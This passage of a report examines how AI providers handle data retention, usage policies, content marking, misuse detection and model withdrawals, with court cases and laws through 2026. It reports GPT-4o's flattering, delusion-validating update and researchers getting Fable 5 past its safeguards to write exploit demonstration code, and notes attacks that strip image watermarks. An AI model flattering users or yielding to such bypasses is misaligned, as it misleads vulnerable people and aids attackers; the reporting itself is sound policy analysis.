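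Anthropic's Clio still has to analyze conversations, so it limits what employees see more than what the company collects. Anthropic excluded some customers with zero-retention agreements from the analysis. The minimum group size protects individuals, but it also hides an attacker who works alone. Clio is therefore useful against mass abuse but much less useful against the rare, dangerous user who is the main reason for keeping records from the strongest models.

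### Promised controls that failed

A court can require a provider to keep data it has promised to delete. In May 2025, in a copyright lawsuit brought by the *New York Times* and others, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT and API content indefinitely, including chats that users had deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and ordinary API customers. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or API customers with zero retention, whose text OpenAI did not store. OpenAI no longer had to keep new data after 26 September 2025, but that October it still held some users' data from April to September.

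The plaintiffs also wanted to read users' chats. OpenAI first offered a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, then proposed to hand over only those that a search linked to the plaintiffs' work. On 5 January 2026 a district judge upheld orders for the whole sample. *When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) explains that the judge thought the smaller number of chats, the removal of identifying details and a protective order limiting the chats' use gave users enough protection. The judge also noted that users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily, unlike people whose calls were secretly recorded.

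Removing names reduces the risk of identification but doesn't eliminate it. In a small town, a rare diagnosis and an employer's name could identify a patient to anyone who lives there. The sample of ChatGPT logs dated from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). It could therefore have included a letter that a doctor pasted into a personal account, but not one sent through the API.

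In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs of the model's output, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported. In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, and Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused it of deleting ChatGPT logs. The allegation illustrates how an opponent in court can see deletion as destroying evidence, even when users see it as the provider keeping its promise.

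Sharing features made other conversations public. In July 2025, Fast Company found nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results, some about mental health and other intimate subjects. The users had created a link to share the chat and ticked a box that let search engines find it, though many had probably not understood what the box did. OpenAI removed the option within a day or so and worked to get the pages out of search results. Forbes reported in August that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's Grok, whose share button did not warn users that this could happen. The simplest safeguard was to keep shared pages out of search engines by default, which only the provider could do.

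Regulators have struggled to impose lasting penalties. On 20 March 2023, a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, soon imposed an emergency ban on the service, and in December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reports that the Garante fined OpenAI mainly for training ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and for not being open enough with users.

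On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the fine, along with an order that OpenAI run a public information campaign. The judgment rested almost entirely on one procedural point of EU data-protection law, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* (2026), so it did not vindicate OpenAI's early handling of personal data. A commentary from the Cross-Border Data Forum (2026) questioned the size of the fine but called the underlying findings "difficult to contest on the merits". Three years after the fault, users still had no ruling on whether the training was lawful.

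The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the FTC relies largely on its power to stop unfair or deceptive practices, which can include a company breaking its own privacy policy. CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had confirmed subpoenas to both companies over possible consumer-protection violations. The FTC reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

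The FTC has not announced any finding against either company. Its inquiry covers both safeguards and privacy policies, so each company has to address both. A provider may have deceived its customers if it keeps more records than it promised or advertises monitoring it can no longer carry out.

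## Usage policies, licences and cutting off access

The contract that contains a provider's promises about data also limits what the customer may do, usually in a separate document called the usage policy. The policy can forbid using the model for certain purposes, which a classifier often can't detect from the text alone. But the policy doesn't change how the model answers, so a customer who breaks it gets the same service as everyone else until somebody notices.

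### How terms pass down the chain

The homework company accepts the provider's terms when it opens its API account. The school signs a contract with the homework company, and the pupil agrees at most to the school's rules. The provider has no contract with the pupil, and a court would be unlikely to hold a twelve-year-old to one. OpenAI's 2025 business terms therefore make the customer responsible for its end users. If a pupil uses the app to torment a classmate, OpenAI can act against the homework company. The company therefore needs matching rules in its contract with the school, and the right to close a pupil's account.

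A cloud company can also stand between the AI provider and the customer. The US Defense Department used Anthropic's Claude through partner platforms, and it was those partners who agreed to the usage policy for military work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Some terms ban a use outright, and others set conditions on it. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 ruled out uses such as developing weapons. They allowed tailored medical or legal advice only with "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". A clinic can easily meet that condition by having a doctor read each answer. OpenAI can't see whether the doctor did, so in practice it relies on the clinic to enforce the condition.

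### Which risks each side keeps

OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms divided the financial risks in much the same way. Both companies supplied their services "as is", meaning they did not promise that answers would be correct. With some exceptions, both capped what either side could recover at the fees paid over the previous twelve months. If the homework company paid $40,000 a year and a fault in the model forced it to refund $300,000 to schools, such a cap would let it recover at most $40,000.

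Both providers also indemnified customers, promising to cover their costs if an outsider sued claiming that the service infringed its intellectual property. In return, customers indemnified the provider against claims arising from misuse.

| Event | Provider usually bears | Deployer usually bears |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sues over copyright in an answer | Legal costs and damages, if a paying business customer followed the terms | Claims caused by its own inputs or changes |
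| A wrong answer causes a loss | At most about a year's fees | The rest |
| A user breaks the usage policy | Little | Suspension, and the cost of resulting claims against the provider |
| The provider suspends the account | Lost fees | Lost business, and refunds to its own customers |

The copyright indemnity puts the risk on the company that chose the training data, which is sensible. The cap on damages is harder to defend, because it leaves the deployer to pay most of the cost of a fault in the model that only the provider can correct. Large customers can negotiate better terms, while a small app company generally has to accept the standard ones. These clauses bind only the companies that signed them, so an injured patient or pupil can still sue either company.

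### Enforcement against customers and outsiders

A provider that finds a customer of its hosted model in breach of its terms can start with a warning or a rate limit, which caps how many requests an account may send. It can then suspend the account, as OpenAI did with the maker of the Kumma bear. Suspension takes effect within minutes and doesn't require a court order, but it also cuts off the product's innocent users. A provider will therefore hesitate longer to suspend an app with a million users than one with fifty, although the larger app can do more harm.

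Court action is slower, but it can reach people who were never customers. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a Virginia court. It accused them of using stolen customer credentials to get into its Azure OpenAI service, bypassing its safeguards and selling access. Some buyers made sexual images of celebrities. The court let Microsoft seize a website that was central to the business, and in February 2025 the company named four defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

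Microsoft relied on computer-misuse law, among other statutes. It had found the scheme in July 2024, five months before it sued, and had cut off the access it knew about without waiting for a court. In practice, Microsoft mainly gained the website and the names from the lawsuit, since an American court will struggle to collect damages from people in Iran or Vietnam. The case also matters to honest deployers because providers' terms commonly make a customer responsible for activity under its account. A company that loses its key may therefore have to explain what strangers did with it.

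### Open-weight licences

An open-weight licence can contain the same bans, but the publisher has no account to suspend. Some publishers barely try to restrict use. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that permits almost any use. OpenAI published gpt-oss under a similarly permissive licence and, in a short policy, asks users to obey the law. Meta's licence for its Llama models is stricter. It lists prohibited uses, requires anyone who passes the model on to pass on the licence too, and requires users to delete the model if Meta terminates their licence.

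Meta can terminate a Llama licence for a breach only after it learns of the breach. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's military had built an intelligence tool on an early Llama model, although Meta's policy prohibited military use. Meta said the use was unauthorised. The researchers had described the tool in a published paper, and would probably have gone unnoticed if they had published nothing.

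The legal basis of these licences is also uncertain. Copyright protects human authorship, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers model weights, which a training program computes. If it doesn't, the licence is only a contract between the publisher and whoever accepted it, and might not bind someone who got the weights from a third party. Anonymous people who modify models cause the most concern, but the terms do little to stop them and are most useful against established companies, which have lawyers and reputations and can be found.

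### What providers disclose about enforcement

Outsiders can't easily tell how often providers enforce their policies. Anthropic has published half-yearly totals of the accounts it bans, the appeals it receives and the appeals that succeed. OpenAI has described selected groups whose accounts it closed. A total of banned accounts is hard to interpret because it could rise when misuse grows, when detection improves or when one spammer opens thousands of accounts. A school choosing an app would find it more useful to know how many business customers the provider had suspended and why.

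The most systematic comparison is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores companies on 100 kinds of information they could disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. Their average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Information about how people use the models after release, and how that use affects the economy, was among the scarcest. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored in the middle. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one.

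The 17-point fall overstates the decline in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the researchers changed the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. They also added companies, including two of the three lowest scorers. But some companies did stop publishing information they had once disclosed, which the harder indicators don't explain.

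Regulation may be helping a little. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models scored slightly higher than the others, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. But more open companies may have been more willing to sign. The non-profit Partnership on AI tracks four practices in its 2026 review of 13 providers, including the reporting of incidents and policy violations, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

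### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, shows what can happen when the customer is stronger than the provider.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic loosened its usage policy for them, and by January 2026 the policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means and could not directly see how the Department used the model. The version for national-security users recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic could not read them.

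In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that no supplier should have a veto over the military. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) made the practical case for this position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. If a supplier of critical software keeps control over lawful military uses, commanders can't be sure the software will be available when they need it.

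Anthropic replied that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. It accepted that military decisions belong to the Department and offered to help the Department move to another supplier. The weapons argument is the stronger reason for a supplier to restrict use, because a developer knows more than its customer about how its model fails. The surveillance argument is mainly a judgement that the law is inadequate. A company may refuse to sell on that ground, but it has less claim to expertise there.

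On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth made a formal risk determination on 3 March. Three days later the Department ordered Anthropic's products out of its systems within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, recounted in April that the Department had also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and stopped other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor.

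Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two procurement laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a proper chance to respond. The government had dropped its main technical argument, that Anthropic kept secret access to Claude inside military systems, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin also noted that the Department had kept negotiating with Anthropic despite portraying it as a saboteur. She added that the Department was free to choose another supplier.

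The D.C. Circuit, reviewing the use of the other law, ruled for the government two to one on 25 September. In the majority's view, the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it performing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing, she had said she saw no evidence of malice and called the Department's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

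On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Meanwhile the Department can keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work.

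The judges differed partly because they looked at different kinds of control. Lin stressed that Anthropic can't access a model once it is running inside a military system. The appeals court's majority worried about how Anthropic might design the model, which a provider still controls for each new version. A provider needs some of this power to enforce its terms at all, but having a great deal of it gives a military customer a reason to look for another supplier, even if the provider is honest.

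Both courts ruled on the penalties, and neither ordered the Department to accept the two restrictions or Anthropic to drop them. Anthropic's leverage was its ability to refuse the sale, but when it refused, it lost its contracts and the Department could still buy a model elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. A company's usage policy can therefore prevent a particular use of its own model, but preventing that use of AI altogether would require a law or the same terms from every capable supplier.

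### Marks on AI-generated content

The one safeguard that legislators want to survive the whole chain is a machine-readable mark in AI-generated content, meant to show a platform or a newspaper where a picture came from. There are two main kinds of mark.

Metadata is a record attached to the file. In the most common format, Content Credentials, the record names the tool that made the image and carries a digital signature, so nobody can alter it unnoticed. But a screenshot doesn't include the record, and many websites discard it when they process an upload. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description.

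A watermark is part of the content itself. An image generator makes slight changes across the whole picture that people can't see but a detector can recognise. Watermarks can survive a screenshot or a crop but not always a deliberate attack. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reported an automated attack that removed 93% to 99% of the marks left by one of the tougher schemes, compared with 3% at most for simpler attacks.

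Text is harder to mark because it offers fewer places to hide anything. Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a statistical method. Before the model picks each word, a secret rule sorts the vocabulary into favoured and other words, and the model leans towards the favoured ones. A detector that knows the rule counts them. If half the vocabulary is favoured each time, the strength of the evidence is:

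*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) / √(*n*/4)

Here *n* is the number of words, *g* is the number of favoured words, and *z* measures how far *g* lies above what chance would produce. Suppose the model picks favoured words 70% of the time. A 200-word answer then has about 140 of them, compared with 100 in ordinary writing, and *z* is about 5.7. Chance would produce that in fewer than one text in 10 million. If a pupil replaces half the words, the count falls to about 120 and *z* to 2.8, which about one in 400 essays written without the model would reach. An unedited 20-word answer scores only 1.8. A school that checked thousands of short answers this way would accuse many innocent pupils.

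Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers whose systems generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output so that machines can detect it. The marks must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. Deployers that publish deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, audio or video of real people, places or events, must tell the audience that the content is fake. They must also disclose when text that informs the public on matters of public interest was written by AI, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

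These duties began on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. Under the Act, someone who uses AI for purely personal purposes isn't a deployer, so a private person who posts a deepfake has no labelling duty under Article 50. The provider's hidden mark may be the only one on that content. The Act also doesn't expressly require the next company in the chain to keep the marks intact. The first draft of the EU's voluntary code on marking, from December 2025, called for several layers of marks and asked providers to forbid their removal through contractual terms.

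### California's rule for disabled marks

California's AI Transparency Act, passed as SB 942 in 2024, wrote the downstream duty into law for images, video and audio, but not text. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that legislators postponed the Act's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. Under the original text, a provider that licensed its system to another company had to require by contract that the company keep the marking of AI-generated content working. If the provider learned that a licensee had disabled the marking, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours.

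That rule lasted less than two months before SB 1000 replaced it on 30 September 2026. According to the bill's text on CalMatters (2026), a provider that knows an identifiable licensee has broken the marking rules must, within 72 hours, either end the licensee's authorisation or send it a notice. A licensee that gets a notice has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and must tell the provider which it did. If the licensee does neither, or doesn't reply, the provider must report the licensee to the state's attorney general.

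The new procedure is fairer to a licensee that broke the marking by accident, which could previously have lost its product within four days. It also allows unmarked content to keep appearing for up to a week after the provider finds out. The choice between ending the authorisation and sending a notice seems to leave a gap for open-weight models. A publisher can comply by ending the authorisation, but the licensee's copy keeps working, and the duty to inform the attorney general seems to arise only after a notice. A publisher that wanted the marks restored would do better to send the notice.

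The duty also depends on what the provider knows. Under SB 1000, providers need not monitor or investigate their licensees. An anonymous person who downloads a model and strips out the marking is not an "identifiable" licensee, so the publisher has nobody to notify. Requiring more would be unrealistic for downloaded weights. But a provider that hosts the system could easily check for missing marks, and the law gives it no incentive to do so.

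Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that SB 1000 also removed SB 942's threshold, which had limited the law to systems with more than a million monthly users. A small company that alters an image generator and offers it to Californians may therefore count as a provider with its own duty to mark. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation for a provider, so 30 days without marks would cost at least $150,000, which would hurt a small company far more than a large one.

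On 1 January 2027, the duties extend to other companies. Sites that offer models for download may no longer knowingly provide ones that lack the required marking, including altered copies whose makers nobody can identify. Large online platforms must look for the marks and show users what they find. The platforms' duty will probably help ordinary viewers more, since the *Washington Post* test found that a video file can contain a mark without viewers learning of it.

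## Finding misuse, reporting it, and correcting or withdrawing a tool

Usage policies and content marks achieve little unless somebody notices a breach and acts on it. After release, a provider has to notice signs of a problem, assess them, choose a remedy, tell the people affected and check that the remedy worked. It can do some of these things well and still fail. For example, OpenAI identified and banned a ChatGPT user who later carried out a school shooting, but it did not tell the police.

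### From signal to remedy

Many signals of misuse come from the provider's own classifiers. In account-level detection, the provider adds up an account's flags over weeks and looks for details it shares with other accounts, such as a phone number, a payment card or a device. The provider can then recognise a banned user who comes back, if the new account shares a detail with the old one. Other signals come from users, outside researchers, journalists and the police.

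Staff then have to review the flagged accounts, which takes time. Suppose a provider flags 1,000 accounts a day and each takes ten minutes to review. That is about 167 hours of work, or a full day for 21 people. If more sensitive detection raises the number of flags tenfold, the provider needs about 210 reviewers, or the same staff can spend only one minute on each account.

The remedies run from a ban on one account to the withdrawal of a model.

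| Remedy | Usual speed on a hosted model | Who else pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban an account | Minutes | Nobody, or all of an app's users if the account belongs to the app company |
| Tighten a filter | Minutes to move a threshold; days or weeks to train a new classifier | People whose harmless requests it now blocks |
| Disable a feature | Hours | Everyone who uses the feature |
| Return to an earlier version | About a day | Everyone who had come to rely on the newer version |
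| Withdraw the model | Hours | All its users, including companies with no substitute ready |

A provider should normally choose the mildest remedy that stops the harm. But a precise repair often takes longest to build, while a switch that turns everything off already exists. A provider should therefore sometimes use a drastic remedy for a few days, then replace it with a narrower one. It also owes its deployers prompt notice, because a school can't explain a change in its homework app if it doesn't know about the change.

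### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update is a well-documented example of a provider returning to an earlier version of a model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change rewarded the model for answers like those users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery.

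Before release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests, none of which measured flattery, looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing the new version of ChatGPT's model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from its monitoring and the complaints that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. That took about 24 hours, so some users had the faulty model for up to five days.

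The prompt change was a stopgap because the fault came from training. Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues argue similarly about security in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026), writing that controls added at deployment can seldom repair a compromise introduced during development. OpenAI could remove the fault completely because it still had an older model it trusted.

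Customers lost little in the reversal, since the update was only a few days old, but the days before it did more harm. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, and the company acknowledged that the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. It did not estimate how many people this harmed. Organisations whose staff used ChatGPT had no warning, because OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it. Companies that use the API can usually stay on a dated version of a model, which protects them from bad updates but means they have to switch versions to get good ones.

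OpenAI promised to test for flattery before each launch, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good, and to announce even small updates. The second promise is the most useful. A flattery test would catch this fault if it happened again, but nobody had thought to measure it before, and only the testers' vague unease could have warned OpenAI of it.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

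Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew both three days later on the government's order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It was a letter from the Commerce Department that required a licence before any foreign person could have access, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone.

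The government feared that hostile groups could get past the safeguards. Anthropic replied in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the danger and that the known technique was narrow. Anthropic later tested eight other models, and all of them could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with access to those models could repeat the tests. If the result is right, the withdrawal denied attackers almost nothing, because they could have used another model that was still on sale.

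A better argument for the order is that officials could not know on the first evening how far the technique reached, and that suspending a hosted model is reversible while a serious attack may not be. This justifies a few days' pause for testing more easily than a pause of more than two weeks. It also supports having a process for deciding when to pause, which barely existed. S&P Global (2026) reported that other agencies did not formally review the order before it went out, and that the official in charge of export controls said no such review was necessary.

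Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique, and government researchers tested the old and new safeguards. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 back for a limited group. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts that group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after about two and a half weeks offline. Anthropic gave no firm date to customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, promising only to restore their access as quickly as it could.

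Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. They got no notice, but Anthropic's other models kept working, so a company could switch if its software allowed it. The damage was also limited because the model had been out for only three days, and few businesses can build much around a product in that time. The same order a year after launch would have stopped far more work. A lasting drawback was that the new classifier blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

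Deployers should keep a second model tested and ready. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that companies may need to work out how to establish their users' nationality. Checking nationality would have let Anthropic keep serving Americans, but every user would have had to provide proof of citizenship to guard against a rare event.

After the episode, Anthropic also opened a programme for outside researchers to report ways around Fable 5's cyber safeguards, announced a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and promised to tell the government quickly about significant findings. Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence before the order, so sharing the Amazon report sooner might have led to the classifier without the shutdown.

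### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Both of those corrections dealt with a fault in a model. A dangerous user is a different problem, because someone banned from the service can still harm people.

In February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account. According to one lawsuit, the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning".

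OpenAI's vice president of global policy told Canada's AI minister in a letter that staff had reviewed the account to decide whether it broke the usage policy and whether to tell the police (O'Leary, 2026). They banned the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. Fortune (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police.

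The victims' lawyers dispute that account. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports on 30 complaints filed in September. The complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that its public relations team overruled them. OpenAI calls this false. The complaints make part of the claim "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they have no first-hand knowledge.

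After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for recognising banned users missed. The company found that account only after her name became public. The ban may have reduced what OpenAI knew about her, because its staff had no reason to watch an account they had not connected to her.

OpenAI also seems to have had no ready contact with the Canadian police. Seek Your Sounds reports that, according to the provincial government, OpenAI met provincial officials the day after the shooting, in a meeting arranged earlier, and did not mention the account. It asked them for an RCMP contact a day later.

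According to O'Leary's letter, OpenAI now consults mental-health and behavioural experts on difficult cases, and can refer someone even if they have not named a target, a method and a time. The company promised a direct line to the Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban. O'Leary wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the 2025 account if it discovered the account today.

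She dated some of this work to "several months ago", and in *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*, Global News reports that it could not get OpenAI to say exactly when the criteria changed. The date matters because, if OpenAI loosened them before February, reviewing the accounts it had recently banned might have led it to report this one to the police in time. A provider that changes its threshold should review at least its most serious old cases.

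### Canada's response

Canadian law has not yet changed. The government's main proposal, Bill C-34, covers large social media services and major chatbots. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (howardalaw, 2026) reported on 5 December that a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year.

As introduced, the bill would not require a chatbot company to tell the police about anyone. Under the text published by the Parliament of Canada, if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot would have to break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The company would also have to tell a new regulator what criteria it uses, "if any", to decide when to notify the police, and how often it has done so. The regulator could publish guidance on when to contact the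 police, according to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers. Fines could reach C$20 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The words "if any" mean that a company with no criteria could comply by saying so. The disclosure rule would still be useful, because the public knows very little about how many people AI companies refer to the police or how many of those referrals turn out to be justified.

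British Columbia's premier called for a national reporting threshold, and its attorney general asked for changes to the Criminal Code (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney said in September that Parliament would address AI safety, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge shooter. It was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a separate law (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

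### Arguments over a duty to tell the police

The case for a duty to report starts with the fact that the police can find out whether a person owns guns or has threatened a neighbour, and can visit them, while a provider sees only the conversation. Besides Tumbler Ridge, Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) lists three other attacks since 2025 in which the suspects allegedly used ChatGPT to prepare, including a stabbing at a Finnish school.

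A duty would also leave less of the decision to companies with an interest in the answer. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are those who profit from them. This argument holds even if OpenAI's account of its own decision is true, because outsiders could not check it at the time.

False alarms are the main objection to referring users to the police. Suppose 10 million people in a country use chatbots and ten of them are planning an attack. A provider that catches eight of the ten, and wrongly refers one in 10,000 of the others, sends the police eight real cases and about 1,000 mistaken ones. With a stricter threshold, it might catch five and wrongly refer only 100 people, which spares 900 people a police visit but misses three more attackers. OpenAI has argued that such visits can cause distress, and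 they can be dangerous when the person is in a mental-health crisis.

Penalties could increase needless referrals. If a company risks a huge fine for missing a threat but nothing for a needless referral, it will refer almost anyone who worries it. A law could reduce that incentive by protecting companies that followed a reasonable process but judged a case wrongly.

People may also stop confiding in chatbots if they expect the police to read their conversations. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts might otherwise have told a chatbot and accepted its advice to get help. Others would move to an open-weight model on their own computer. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article in the Epoch Times, argues that even the current bill will cause self-censorship and expose chats to police review. Its reading of the crisis rule is strained,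 because directing users to a service is different from reporting them. The worry about self-censorship is more serious, though nobody has measured how large the effect would be.

The constitution limits what Parliament can require. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill may affect. A duty to hand private conversations to the police would affect both rights more than a duty to disclose criteria would.

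US law already requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, but that duty is a limited guide to reporting threats. The material is itself illegal and a reviewer can usually recognise it, whereas assessing a threat requires predicting what somebody will do.

The wording of a duty to refer threats would matter more than whether one exists. OpenAI says its reviewers looked for credible and imminent planning and decided that the user's account did not meet that test. A statute with the same test would not have changed that decision. To make a difference, it would have to cover credible threats that have no date, and false alarms are also more common among those. The best case is for a narrow duty to refer credible threats to kill or seriously injure other people, after a trained person has read the conversation. It should come with published figures on how many referrals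 proved justified, so that lawmakers could adjust the threshold using evidence they don't have today.

### Deadlines for reporting serious incidents in the EU

A duty to warn would apply before anyone is hurt, whereas the EU's incident rules mostly apply afterwards and are meant to help regulators and providers prevent similar incidents.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. They apply to providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many tools for hiring, education and medical care. A serious incident is a system failure that leads, directly or indirectly, to death, a breach of fundamental-rights law, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, sets similar deadlines for the most capable models, which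 the Act describes as posing systemic risk.

| What happened | AI Act, Article 73: high-risk systems | Code of Practice: most capable general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model's weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
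| Updates if the incident continues | No fixed interval | At least every 4 weeks |
| Final report | No fixed date | Within 60 days of resolution |

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between its AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The Article's reporting deadlines are outer limits, and the provider may send an incomplete first report to meet them.

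So far, only the right-hand column matters in practice. The Act has required providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. The Code sets deadlines in days for companies that signed it, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies that did not sign have the same legal duty but no fixed deadlines. Legislators have postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so the Article 73 deadlines apply to almost nothing until then.

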